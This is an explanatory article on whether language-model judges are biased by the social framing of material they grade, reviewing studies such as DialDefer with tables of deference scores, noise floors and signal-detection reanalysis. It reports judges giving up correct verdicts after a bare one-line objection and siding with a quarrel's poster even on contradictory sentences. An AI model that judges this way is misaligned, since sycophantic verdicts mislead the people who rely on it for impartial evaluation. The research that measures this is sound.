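# Can the social dynamics of a conversation bias a language model that is asked to judge it?

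## What a language-model judge is, and how its impartiality can be tested

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of human writing to write text in reply to a prompt. An LLM judge is such a model asked to grade, compare or rule on material that others produced. It usually receives one or two pieces of text and an instruction about what to decide, and returns a label from a short list. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) observe in *JudgeSense* that LLM judges are cheap and fast, and track human preferences closely enough that they have replaced human graders in much of the evaluation of AI systems.

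The most familiar use of language-model judges is in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. A judge can score the answers when they are free text. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, uses GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to score answers on qualities such as factual correctness. In moderation, a judge labels a post toxic or benign, or a chatbot's reply safe or unsafe. Developers also use judges in training, where the verdicts replace human ratings. The model being trained learns to produce answers that the judge rates highly, so it can pick up a consistent bias from the judge. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, lists all three uses.

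The use of chatbots to settle disputes is less well documented. On the Reddit forum r/AmIOverreacting, people post private chat logs and ask strangers for an impartial verdict on who behaved badly. In *From Fact to Judgment*, Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025) think it highly likely that many more people put such quarrels to a chatbot in private, but they give no count.

Judges work in two formats. In pointwise judging, the model grades one item on its own. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) describes this format in MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn prompts, where the judge reads a single answer and gives it a mark from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, the model chooses the better of two items. In Arena-Hard, which *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) re-examined, the judge compares a candidate model's answer with a baseline model's answer to the same prompt and decides which is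 better or whether they tie.

Scoring answers separately and comparing them directly can give different results for the same material. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers both ways. When scored separately on a ten-point scale, the answers in a pair differed by an average of 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other. The same judges still picked winners when asked to compare the answers. Factors other than quality can easily decide a choice between two nearly equal answers.

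Developers normally compare a judge's verdicts with expert labels before deploying it, and accept it if the two agree often enough. This shows that the judge is right on average, but not whether its verdict on a given answer would have changed if the answer's author had sounded more confident or been named.

### Sycophancy without a user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with or please a person at the expense of accuracy. Researchers first studied it in the simplest setting, where a model answers a user whose views it knows (early work cited in *ELEPHANT* includes Perez and colleagues, 2023, and Sharma and colleagues, 2024). *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The experimenter writes a belief into the prompt, for instance that the user thinks Nice is the capital of France, and checks whether the model's answer moves away from the truth to match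 it. The common explanation is that companies tune chatbots on human preferences between replies, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. Cheng and colleagues have since widened the idea to cover flattery of a user's self-image where no fact is at stake, but the model is still pleasing the user.

A judge of somebody else's conversation has no such person in front of it. Strictly speaking a user still submits the material, but that user has expressed no opinion about it. This is third-party judgment, a ruling on an exchange in which the judge takes no part, and Rabbani and colleagues asked in 2025 whether the social dynamics of the conversation under evaluation could make the judge sycophantic all the same. The answer was not obvious beforehand. If the habit consists in pleasing whoever is typing, it should disappear once that person has no stake. If training has instilled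 a broader readiness to go along with whatever a person asserts, it should survive. (Their five models moved, though not all in the same direction.)

### The fixed-content test

Rabbani and colleagues took 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions that gives each question a best correct and a best incorrect answer. They turned each question into four items. Two items presented the answers as plain statements, one correct and one incorrect, and the judge had to say whether the statement was correct. In the other two, a speaker gave one of these answers in a two-line dialogue, and the judge had to say whether the speaker was correct.

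Every experiment on the question holds the content fixed, changes one social cue, and counts the verdicts that change. A social cue signals who is speaking, how confidently, or with whose backing, but adds no argument on the merits. A flip is a change of verdict between the two versions. Since the merits are the same in both, an impartial judge should not flip, and the experimenter can detect a flip without knowing which verdict was right. An experimenter who knows the right answer can also tell whether the flip introduced an error or corrected one.

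The set also contains both true and false claims, which matters because a judge that merely became more agreeable would do better on the true ones and worse on the false ones, so its average accuracy might hardly change.

The same design works for non-social cues, and the best-known result concerns the order of answers in pairwise judging. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that swapping the two answers changed 32.0% of the verdicts of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 14.7% of those of MiniMax-M2.7, a much more accurate judge. Judges respond to many things besides merit, so a changed verdict does not by itself establish sycophancy.

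### The noise floor

A judge does not always return the same verdict twice, even when the prompt is identical. The share of verdicts that change on repetition is called the noise floor. Engineers try to suppress this noise by fixing the model version and setting the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, to zero, but verdicts can still change. Yorke did both with GPT-4.1, ran Arena-Hard's default judging setup three times in one day, and found that the verdict (a win for the candidate, a win for the baseline or a tie) changed between runs on 21.2% of the prompts. The overall score moved by only about a point because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards the candidate and 49 towards the baseline.

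Other measurements from 2026 give quite different floors.

| Study | Judges and material | What varied between runs | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yorke | GPT-4.1 under eight sets of instructions, 500 answer pairs | Nothing | 2.0% to 21.2%, depending on the instructions |
| Ayyagari | Four Gemini and Claude judges, two pairwise benchmarks | Nothing | 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on judge and benchmark |
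| Bellibatlu and colleagues | 25 judges, 250 TruthfulQA statements | Nothing | 0% to 14.8%, depending on the judge |
| Yagubyan | Two small OpenAI judges, 29 close answer pairs | Order of the two answers; temperature at 1 | 13.6% of trials departed from the majority verdict |
| *Jagged Judges* | Nine judges, 14 tasks | An average over plain repeats, added random characters and swapped order | 2% to 9%, depending on the judge |

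The rows do not all use the same measure. Yagubyan ran each comparison 50 times and counted the trials that went against the majority. If 43 of the 50 trials agree, that rate is 14%, but two trials drawn at random will disagree about a quarter of the time. The second figure is closer to what Yorke and Ayyagari report. Yagubyan also chose closely matched pairs and shuffled the order of the answers, so some of the changes may be due to position. Ayyagari's four judges all ran on one cloud platform, and other providers' servers may behave differently.

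Even so, much of the spread looks real. In Yorke's runs, the judge changed 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes when it reasoned before ruling, but only 2.0% to 7.0% when it returned just a label. Close calls were also less stable. Among prompts that the default setup had scored as an exact tie, 43.4% changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% of those where it had expressed a strong preference. Many experimenters select difficult or borderline items in order to see any effect, so they also get a high baseline rate of changed outcomes.

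Yorke's comparison of instructions shows why a test of a judge should include repeat runs with nothing changed. When she told the judge to put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes differed from those under the default instructions. But repeating the default instructions changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts, and repeating the accuracy-first instructions changed it on 19.3%. Subtracting the average of these two rates from 26.9% leaves 6.7 percentage points, so about three quarters of the apparent effect was noise. The same correction applies when testing whether a speaker's name or confident tone affects the judge.

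Both versions need to be repeated, because their floors can differ. For the instructions that asked for only a label, Yorke gets an excess of 20.5 points by subtracting the default's floor, 36.0 by subtracting the label-only floor, and 28.2 by subtracting the average of the two floors.

Subtraction can mislead in the other direction too. Bellibatlu and colleagues asked each judge the same thing twice in identical words and then in different words, and took as their measure

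agreement across wordings − agreement with itself,

which is negative when rewording costs more than repetition does. A judge that already contradicts itself often has little agreement left to lose, so the difference shrinks towards zero and a noisy judge passes for a steady one. In a pilot, a wrongly set parameter had pushed self-agreement down to 0.864, and the whole effect vanished. They now decline to interpret any result where self-agreement falls below 0.90.

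Their main finding is that rewording a neutral instruction can change a judge's verdicts, which matters for experiments on framing (how the same content is presented). On TruthfulQA statements, replacing one neutral instruction with another, such as asking whether a statement is "accurate" instead of "factually correct", lowered agreement by an average of 5.7 points beyond the drop from repeating the same prompt. One 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the same verdict on 99.8% of statements when the prompt was repeated, but its agreement fell by 11.4 points when the instruction was reworded. So a judge can be almost perfectly consistent on repeated prompts and still react to phrasing that carries no social signal.

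Rabbani and colleagues report no repeat runs. They argue instead that random sensitivity would scatter verdicts in both directions, whereas a judge that accepts more true claims and more false claims from a speaker shows a bias in one direction. This is a reasonable answer to the concern about noise, but a weaker one to the concern about rewording. Their two versions differ in the question put to the judge as well as in the presence of a speaker, and one phrasing may draw more yeses than the other.

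### Four places for a cue

Experiments also differ in where they put the cue. The claim that sugar makes children hyperactive, a misconception that Rabbani and colleagues use as an example, can illustrate the difference.

With speaker labels, the only social cue is that someone made the claim. The judge reads either a statement that sugar may make children hyper or a dialogue in which Speaker 1 asks how sugar affects children and Speaker 2 replies with the same words. In the illustration, GPT-4o rejects the statement because it lacks consistent scientific support, but judges Speaker 2 correct, citing common belief and anecdote.

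The cue can also be in the wording of the graded material. One answer might say that sugar "may" make children hyper, and another that it "definitely" does, without giving any more evidence. Content is hardest to hold fixed with this kind of cue, because a more confident sentence often makes a stronger claim, so a judge can reasonably mark "definitely" down more than "may".

Attaching a note to the material avoids that problem. The experimenter keeps the wording of the answer about sugar the same and adds a note that a paediatrician wrote it, or that most readers agreed with it, then removes the note or swaps one authority for another. However, a paediatrician's backing may be fair evidence when the judge cannot check the claim itself.

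Finally, the cue can come in a message sent to the judge after its verdict. For example, after the judge rules that the claim about sugar is false, a user might reply that the answer is incorrect and ask for a re-evaluation. *Jagged Judges* varies the strength of this pushback, using mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to expert authority and an invented consensus of reviewers. Unlike the others, the counterargument may contain a reason to change the verdict.

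A message after the verdict also brings back a user with a view, the setting where sycophancy was already familiar. The experimenter now compares an earlier and a later verdict in one conversation, rather than verdicts on two separate prompts as with labels, wording and notes. Repeating the original prompt gives only a rough baseline for how often the verdict would change anyway, because being asked to rule again may lead a judge to change its verdict whatever the tone of the request. A neutral request for a second ruling would be the closer control.

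*Jagged Judges* concedes that most judges in use today rule once and probably never receive a reply. It gives automated moderation appeals as an example of how that could change. If a platform labelled a parent's post about sugar as misinformation, the parent could write back to contest the label, or have another model do it, and the judge that issued the ruling would have to decide whether to uphold it.

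## The same claim judged as a statement and as a speaker's answer

A speaker label is the smallest of these cues, and Rabbani and colleagues tested it on five judges. Each plain statement took the form "The correct answer to X is Y", where X is the question and Y the answer. In the dialogues, Speaker 2 just gave the answer. Both prompts offered the options yes and no, in that order, and asked the judge for its reasoning.

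The five judges were GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small 3, Google's Gemma 3 12B, and two of Meta's Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Rabbani and colleagues chose small models because they are cheap and developers often use them as judges. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Judge | True claim, as a statement | True claim, from a speaker | False claim, as a statement | False claim, from a speaker |
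|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.2 | 75.1 | 80.3 | 67.3 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 56.6 | 75.4 | 90.4 | 78.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6 | 84.4 | 75.9 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.0 | 37.0 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.3 | 25.7 | 83.5 | 85.5 |

With a speaker present, GPT-4o mini did 14.9 points better on true claims and 13.0 points worse on false ones. Mistral Small 3 and Gemma showed the same pattern, with changes of similar size. For all three models, the probability of such lopsided changes arising by chance is below 0.0001 under McNemar's test, which compares the number of items that changed in one direction with the number that changed in the other.

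Llama 3.1 8B became more critical when claims came from a speaker. It accepted fewer true claims (p = 0.0008) and rejected slightly more false ones, though the second change could easily be chance (p = 0.10). Llama 3.2 3B hardly changed. Both models were poor judges of this material to begin with, accepting only about a third of the true claims when they were presented as bare statements.

Rabbani and colleagues report an average performance change of 9.24%, which is the mean absolute value of the ten changes in the table, in percentage points. Overall accuracy changed far less for every judge. GPT-4o mini's rose by about one point, and the largest change was Mistral Small 3's, from 73.5% to 77.0%.

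### A one-line objection

After every correct verdict, the experimenters told the judge, without giving a reason, that its answer was incorrect and asked it to re-evaluate. Comparing the judge's accuracy before and after gives the share of correct verdicts it kept.

| Judge | Accepted a true statement | Accepted a correct speaker | Rejected a false statement | Rejected an incorrect speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
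| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 34% | 27% | 37% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 5% | 16% | 73% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29% | 66% | 70% | 68% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1% | 0% | 21% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | under 1% | 2% | 14% | 61% |

GPT-4o mini judged 60.2% of the true statements correctly at first, but only 5.9% were still judged correctly after the objection. Llama 3.1 8B reversed almost all of its acceptances. According to one of the paper's headings, conversational framing reduces robustness, but in seven of the ten comparisons a larger share of correct verdicts survived when the claim came from a speaker. The differences in the other three were small. The text under the heading is more careful and describes the effect as dependent on the model.

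Every judge reversed "correct" rulings more readily than "incorrect" ones, and the wording of the objection may be partly responsible. "The previous answer is incorrect" can refer to the judge's verdict or to the answer the judge was grading. On the second reading, the message agrees with a judge that has just ruled Speaker 2 incorrect, so that judge would keep its ruling. If the judge has ruled Speaker 2 correct, the message contradicts the ruling on either reading.

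The design is also limited because the experimenters challenged only correct verdicts. Accuracy therefore could not rise, and the data don't show whether the judges would have given up their mistakes just as quickly. The experimenters also didn't include a control in which they neutrally asked for a second ruling.

### What the Dialogic Deference Score counts

Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues (2026), in *DialDefer*, extended the comparison of statements and speakers to more subjects, and they introduced a score for it. They use "dialogic deference" for the tendency to agree more readily with a claim when a speaker makes it. The Dialogic Deference Score (DDS) is

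DDS = (accuracy on correct speakers − accuracy on true statements) − (accuracy on incorrect speakers − accuracy on false statements).

A positive score means deference and a negative one means scepticism. For GPT-4o mini, the accuracies in the table above give +14.9 for the first bracket and −13.0 for the second, so the DDS is 27.9 points.

The formula looks like a measure of accuracy, but it reduces to something simpler. Let H be the share of true claims that the judge calls correct, and F the share of false claims that it calls correct. Accuracy on true claims is then H, and accuracy on false claims is 1 − F. Writing "sp" for the speaker version and "st" for the statement version,

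DDS = (H_sp − H_st) − [(1 − F_sp) − (1 − F_st)]

= (H_sp − H_st) + (F_sp − F_st).

Each question supplies one true claim and one false claim, so the judge's overall rate of saying "correct" is (H + F) / 2, and the DDS is twice the rise in that rate. GPT-4o mini called 40.0% of the statements and 53.9% of the speakers correct, a rise of just under 14 points, which doubles to a DDS of 27.9.

*DialDefer* says at one point that framing "can shift LLM judgments by over 30 percentage points", but DDS is twice the change in how often the judge says yes, so a DDS of 30 means the judge said yes 15 points more often.

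The change in average accuracy is the sum of the two brackets divided by two, whereas the DDS is their difference. A judge can therefore have a large DDS and an unchanged average, which is the stated reason for inventing the score. But the average stays the same only because half the claims are true. With a different mix of claims, the same shift could look to an operator like an improvement or a serious fault. At the error rates in the table, GPT-4o mini's accuracy would rise from 62% on statements to 74% on speakers if 90% of the claims were true, but fall from 78% to 68% if only 10% were true.

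### A lower threshold with the same discernment

A judge that says yes more often may have become worse at telling true claims from false ones, or it may need less evidence to say yes. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates these possibilities. It treats each claim as producing evidence of some strength within the judge, here a language model. The strengths for true claims and for false claims are assumed to form two overlapping bell curves, with a higher average for true claims. The judge says yes whenever the evidence passes a threshold.

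Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. A judge with a sensitivity of 0 is guessing. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive criterion means that the judge leans towards no, and a negative one means that it leans towards yes. Both follow from H and F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

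c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

When GPT-4o mini judged statements, H was 0.602 and F, the share of false statements it accepted, was 0.197. Their z values are 0.26 and −0.85, so sensitivity is 1.11 and the criterion is 0.30. When it judged speakers, H was 0.751 and F was 0.327. Their z values are 0.68 and −0.45, so sensitivity is 1.13 and the criterion is −0.11.

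With 790 claims of each kind, the sampling error on each sensitivity is about 0.07, so the difference between 1.11 and 1.13 is well within sampling error. The criterion moved by 0.41, many times its own sampling error. The judge distinguished true claims from false ones about as well as before but said yes more readily. The same calculation for all five judges gives the following results.

| Judge | Sensitivity, statements | Sensitivity, speakers | Criterion, statements | Criterion, speakers |
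|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.11 | 1.13 | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 1.47 | 1.48 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.33 | 1.38 | 0.04 | −0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

In the three judges that became more agreeable, the shift in threshold accounts for nearly all of the change. However, the calculation assumes bell curves of equal width, which can't be checked from yes-or-no answers alone.

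The criteria also make it harder to describe these shifts as "deference". On a balanced set, a judge that favours neither answer has a criterion of 0. Mistral Small 3 was far too reluctant to accept bare statements, and adding a speaker brought its criterion almost exactly to 0, which is why its overall accuracy improved. GPT-4o mini also ended closer to neutral than it began. Only Gemma went from a balanced threshold to one that clearly favoured yes. DDS measures the change from the statement version, but that version isn't necessarily unbiased.

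A shifting threshold is a defect in a judge, even when it happens to shift in a helpful direction. Someone who grades one batch of answers as statements and another as chat transcripts will get different pass rates even if the two batches are equally good.

### Nine subjects and four judges

*DialDefer* repeats the comparison on nine existing question sets, using GPT-4o, its smaller version GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B. Rabbani and colleagues used all of TruthfulQA and samples of 134 to 300 questions from each of the other sets. The listed sizes add up to 2,964 questions, although the total given in the text is 2,864. The researchers built the same four items as before from each question and set the temperature to zero.

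The January 2026 preprint reports average DDS values of +33.8 for Qwen2.5-7B, +29.5 for Gemma, +9.0 for GPT-4o mini and −1.1 for GPT-4o. Those averages include a tenth set, made up of quarrels from Reddit, on which every judge except GPT-4o mini had its highest score. The last row of the table here gives the averages for the nine question sets alone, which are lower.

| Question set | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
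|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvisorQA (everyday advice) | +12.7 | +33.3 | +25.0 | +33.0 |
| HaluEval (fabricated answers) | +9.3 | +11.3 | +16.7 | +23.7 |
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | +9.0 | −5.0 | +14.0 | +40.0 |
| PlausibleQA (plausible wrong answers) | +5.0 | +5.7 | +22.0 | +28.3 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | +3.4 | +16.8 | +26.7 | +39.7 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | +1.3 | +26.3 | +14.0 | +39.7 |
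| AMQA (medical exam questions) | −9.6 | −22.9 | +26.2 | +6.7 |
| HARP (competition mathematics) | −46.7 | −4.3 | +36.0 | +25.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | −53.0 | −3.0 | +26.9 | +32.8 |
| Average of the nine | −7.6 | +6.5 | +23.1 | +29.9 |

The version of *DialDefer* published at ACL in July 2026 covers five models and reports an average of 15.9 points, ignoring sign, compared with 18.4 for the preprint's four models. Both versions report that average accuracy changes by less than two points and conclude that the direction of the shift depends on the subject.

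An average near zero can hide large shifts, as GPT-4o's results show. On graduate-level science questions, it accepted 70.9% of true statements but only 41.8% of the same answers when they came from a speaker, while its rejection rate for false answers rose from 47.8% to 71.6%. Overall, it said yes about 62% of the time to statements and 35% of the time to speakers' answers. The sample was small, at 134 questions, but the 95% confidence interval for the score runs from −66 to −40, entirely below zero. GPT-4o's judgments shifted in nearly the same way on mathematics.

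These large negative scores cancel the modest positive ones elsewhere. GPT-4o's average absolute score over the nine sets is 16.7 points, slightly more than GPT-4o mini's 14.3. *DialDefer*'s description of GPT-4o as near-neutral is true only of the signed average.

Changes in individual verdicts can also cancel out in the DDS. Across the nine sets, when claims were presented as a speaker's answer instead of as statements, GPT-4o wrongly accepted 139 that it had correctly rejected and wrongly rejected 195 that it had correctly accepted. The DDS can be zero even when many verdicts change, so an operator who wants to know how many depend on the format has to count the changes.

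A low score can also mean that the judge gives nearly the same verdict on every claim. GPT-4o mini rejected about 94% of the mathematics claims, right or wrong, in both versions, so its score of −4.3 doesn't show that its judgments are unaffected by the framing.

Rabbani and colleagues interpret the pattern as deference on social and advice questions and divergence on technical ones. AdvisorQA fits this interpretation, since every judge has a positive score on it. SocialIQA fits less well, because GPT-4o scores only 1.3 there. Gemma's result in mathematics doesn't fit either, as it is the highest of the model's nine scores. The clearer division is between the two small open models, which defer on every subject, and the two OpenAI models, which defer on some and diverge on others. Two models in each group are too few to tell whether size, training or developer explains the difference.

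GPT-4o's reversal occurred on subjects it knew little about. Its average accuracy on the science questions was 59.3% for statements and 56.7% for speakers, where chance is 50%. With so little evidence either way, the threshold decides many verdicts. On TruthfulQA, where the same model was right about 86% of the time, attributing the claim to a speaker made little difference. Poor knowledge cannot explain the direction of GPT-4o's shift, however, because Gemma and Qwen did no better on the science questions and became more agreeable.

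### Strict wording or the presence of a speaker

The two versions differ in meaning as well as in whether they mention a speaker. "The correct answer to X is Y" implies that Y is the full answer, and perhaps the only acceptable one, while "Speaker 2 is correct" may just mean that the reply was reasonable. People also use the two expressions differently, so a judge that rejects the first and accepts the second may be interpreting both correctly.

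One of the examples in *DialDefer* fits this objection closely. The question is what archaeologists spend most of their time doing, and TruthfulQA lists "digging" as an incorrect answer. GPT-4o mini rejected the statement as overly simple, because archaeologists also spend time on research and analysis, but it judged the speaker correct because digging is a primary activity. A human examiner might likewise reject a claim as a written definition but accept it as a remark in conversation. The statement version is even odder for advice, since few people would say that there is a single correct answer to how a friend should deal with online harassment.

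A comparison of the two papers strengthens the objection. Both tested GPT-4o mini on all 790 TruthfulQA questions with almost the same dialogue prompt, but they laid out the statement prompt differently. The earlier prompt put the claim after the words "Is this statement correct?" in a block marked as the question. The later one put the claim in its own block, marked as a statement, and asked about it afterwards. GPT-4o mini's DDS was 27.9 in the earlier paper and 16.8 in the later one. Most of that difference comes from its acceptance of statements, which rose from 40.0% to 44.7%. Its acceptance of speakers was nearly the same, at 53.9% and 53.1%.

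So a small layout change with no social content probably had an effect about a third as large as the original one. The papers don't give a version date for GPT-4o mini, so an update by OpenAI could also have contributed. Gemma moved the other way, as its acceptance rate for statements fell from 48.9% in the earlier layout to 46.9% in the later one and its DDS rose from 22.3 to 26.7. Bellibatlu and colleagues had found the same kind of sensitivity when they reworded neutral instructions.

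Strict wording cannot explain all the results in the nine sets, though. One question in PlausibleQA asks for the enrolment of the University of Miami, and the two answers are 16,801 and 17,200. A charitable reader has no more reason to accept the wrong number from a speaker than from a statement. Gemma and Qwen still score +22.0 and +28.3 on PlausibleQA, and they score high in mathematics, where answers are just as definite. If the statement version is stricter, GPT-4o should also have accepted more answers from speakers in science and mathematics, but it accepted far fewer.

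A direct reply to the objection has to keep the wording fixed and change only the speaker. Rabbani and colleagues proposed this test as future work in the first paper, because the labels "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2" might themselves bias the judge. They ran it in *DialDefer* with GPT-4o mini on TruthfulQA, changing only the names in the dialogue. The starting DDS was 28.0, in line with the first paper's result and well above the 16.8 in the table of nine sets.

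| Change to the speaker labels | Change in DDS | Resulting DDS |
|---|---|---|
| The answer comes from "User" | +1.5 | 29.5 |
| Other neutral labels, or names suggesting gender or ethnicity | −5.2 to +2.4 | 22.8 to 30.4 |
| The answer comes from GPT-4o, in an exchange between models | −5.8 | 22.2 |
| The answer comes from Llama, in an exchange between models | −11.5 | 16.5 |
| The answer comes from "LLM" | −16.2 | 11.8 |

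The label "LLM" made a substantial difference. DDS is twice the change in the rate of saying yes, so a fall of 16.2 points means that the judge's acceptance rate fell by 8.1 points, or about 128 of the 1,580 answers it graded. For "User", the change was about 12 answers. Noise could explain a change of 12 but probably not one of 128, because random changes of verdict would largely cancel out. The strictness of "The correct answer to X is Y" cannot explain the drop either, because that sentence belongs to the statement version, which did not change.

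Rabbani and colleagues conclude that models are more reluctant to disagree with a human than with an AI. Their results also fit a simpler explanation. Calling the speaker a user barely raised agreement above the level for "Speaker 2", so the main effect to explain is the drop for machines. A judge might accept fewer answers from an "LLM" because the judge's training data contain many complaints about language models making things up. The label would then be evidence about reliability, as a known record of errors would be, and reluctance to contradict people would not be needed to explain the drop. The two explanations could be tested with a human speaker whom the transcript introduces as a habitual liar. If the judge agreed readily even with that speaker, reluctance to contradict people would be the better explanation.

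With the "LLM" label, GPT-4o mini's DDS is still 11.8, so the model remained more willing to agree with a speaker labelled as a machine than with a bare statement. The paper also describes the label's effect as a swing from deference to scepticism, but its definition of scepticism requires a DDS below zero. The remaining difference could well be an effect of wording, because this condition has no human speaker or speaker's name that could explain it.

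One neutral variant used the labels Q and A, which make the dialogue resemble an ordinary question and answer. If the effect came from a sense of two people talking, those labels should have weakened it considerably, but the change stayed within the narrow range in the table. A cleaner test would show the question and answer without labels and ask whether the answer is correct. Another would keep the strict sentence and have Speaker 2 say it. The Reddit quarrels come closer to this second design because the judged sentence is the same in both versions.

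The label experiment shows that a speaker's identity can change GPT-4o mini's judgments even when the words stay the same. It doesn't show how much of the usual gap between judging a statement and judging a speaker is social, and it covers only one model and one dataset. GPT-4o mini was also the judge whose score changed most when the statement prompt was laid out differently, and Qwen, which had the highest scores, might respond differently to the labels.

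### Small and older judges

The seven models named here all date from 2024 or early 2025, and all except GPT-4o are small. As of October 2026, they are well behind the strongest systems, so their scores should not be applied to current ones. The scores still matter for cheap, large-scale grading, where operators often keep a small model in place for a long time.

A more capable judge would probably have a lower DDS even if it were no more impartial. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 3, which makes it right about 93% of the time on balanced items, and its criterion moves from 0.30 to −0.11, as GPT-4o mini's did. Its DDS would be about 11 instead of 28, because fewer claims would lie close enough to the criterion for the same shift to change the verdict.

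GPT-4o's low score on TruthfulQA is only partly of this kind. Its criterion moved by about 0.08 there, compared with 0.25 for GPT-4o mini in the same paper, so its threshold was steadier on those questions. On graduate science questions, however, its criterion moved by about 0.69 toward saying no. A test of a newer judge should therefore report sensitivity and criterion alongside DDS and include questions that are hard for the judge.

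## Judging real quarrels: the complainant and the narrator called "Me"

In the nine question sets, adding a speaker also changed the sentence the judge had to assess. Rabbani and colleagues kept that sentence fixed in the tenth set, which consists of quarrels from r/AmIOverreacting, where posters share a private chat and ask whether they are overreacting. They collected 2,295 posts and kept 280 after removing deleted posts, very long or very short ones, and anything that was not a two-person conversation in English. The average chat has about 12 turns, and the other party is most often a friend or a boyfriend.

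Posters write in the first person, and a judge might side with whoever says "I". To prevent this, the researchers had a language model rewrite each post in the third person, with the poster as Speaker 2 and the other party as Speaker 1. They told the model to keep every fact and the emotional content. In one example, Speaker 2 asks their father for a lift to the airport, and he refuses because he doesn't want to lose time with visiting relatives. The rewritten posts still gave the background from the poster's side.

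The judge read the background, the chat, and a sentence that neither party had written, either "Speaker 1 is overreacting" or "Speaker 1 is not overreacting". One version presented the sentence as a statement and asked whether it was correct. The other attributed the same words to Speaker 2 and asked whether Speaker 2 was correct.

The researchers used the verdict of the highest-ranked comment on each post as the correct answer, and a team member checked each label. The commenters had judged the poster, so the researchers inverted the verdict to get one for the other party. In 250 of the 280 quarrels, the verdict was that the poster was not overreacting, so "Speaker 1 is overreacting" became the correct sentence. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each judge accepted.

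| Judge | Correct sentence, as a statement | Correct sentence, from the poster | Incorrect sentence, as a statement | Incorrect sentence, from the poster | DDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 53.9 | 29.6 | 72.9 | +57.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.9 | 26.8 | 15.0 | 38.6 | +31.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.6 | 74.6 | 24.3 | 80.4 | +87.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.1 | 55.0 | 19.6 | 55.4 | +68.6 |

All four judges accepted both kinds of sentence more often when the poster said them. Their overall rate of saying yes rose by half the DDS, which is between 16 and 44 points and too much for noise to explain. GPT-4o, which had averaged −7.6 on the nine question sets, scored +57.9 here. (For Gemma, the paper's text gives +86.4 and its tables +87.1.)

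### Accuracy gains on half of the sentences

Rabbani and colleagues also report that the speaker version made the judges more accurate. On the correct sentences alone, Gemma's accuracy rose from 20.0% to 73.3% for the 30 quarrels where commenters thought the poster was overreacting, and from 46.4% to 74.8% for the other 250. Weighted by the number of quarrels, these figures give the 31-point rise in the table, from 43.6% to 74.6%.

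Gemma's accuracy on the incorrect sentences fell from 75.7% to 19.6%, a loss of 56 points (55 in the paper's text), which lowered its overall accuracy from 59.6% to 47.1%. Overall accuracy also fell from 54.8% to 40.5% for GPT-4o, from 52.0% to 44.1% for GPT-4o mini, and from 51.2% to 49.8% for Qwen, so the gain on the correct half does not show better judgment.

The paper makes a similar mistake with what it calls validation bias, a reluctance to say that anyone is overreacting. Its evidence is that the judges did worst on the 30 quarrels where commenters had ruled against the poster. But in those quarrels the inverted label makes "Speaker 1 is not overreacting" the correct sentence, and a judge with this bias should accept it readily. A simpler explanation is that the judges rejected most plain statements of either kind. With only 30 quarrels, the results are also imprecise. GPT-4o accepted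 16 of the 30 correct sentences from the poster, a share with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 71%.

### What the inverted labels affect

The inversion assumes that if one party is not overreacting, the other one is. In the case of the refused lift to the airport, commenters might well think that Speaker 2 has every right to be hurt, and the father would then count as overreacting. He may have been selfish, but turning down a request is hardly an overreaction. A judge that rejected "Speaker 1 is overreacting" would be using the word correctly but would still be marked wrong. According to the limitations section, sometimes both parties overreact, or neither does. This may partly explain why the judges accepted only 31% of the supposedly correct statements on average.

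The DDS would stay the same even if every one of these labels were wrong, because relabelling a quarrel only moves its two sentences from one group to the other.

The judges can also be checked without labels. The two sentences about each quarrel contradict each other, so a consistent judge should accept exactly one of them, and its two acceptance rates should add up to 100%. When the poster said the sentences, Gemma's rates added up to 155%, so in at least 55% of the quarrels it agreed with the poster both that the other party was overreacting and that the other party was not. GPT-4o did the same in at least 27% of the quarrels. With plain statements, the judges erred in the other direction, and GPT-4o mini rejected both sentences in at least 66% of the quarrels.

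### Who is right about the sentence, and who is right in the quarrel

A judge that agrees with both a sentence and its opposite is probably not judging the sentence. In a quarrel, "Is Speaker 2 correct?" can also mean "Is Speaker 2 in the right?", and one of the paper's examples fits this reading. When given a statement, the judge reasoned that Speaker 1 had been dismissive and was indeed overreacting, which was scored as correct. In the speaker version, it ruled that Speaker 2 was correct to feel upset, which was scored as an error. Given those scores, the sentence must have been "Speaker 1 is not overreacting", so the judge accepted a defence of Speaker 1 because Speaker 1 had behaved badly.

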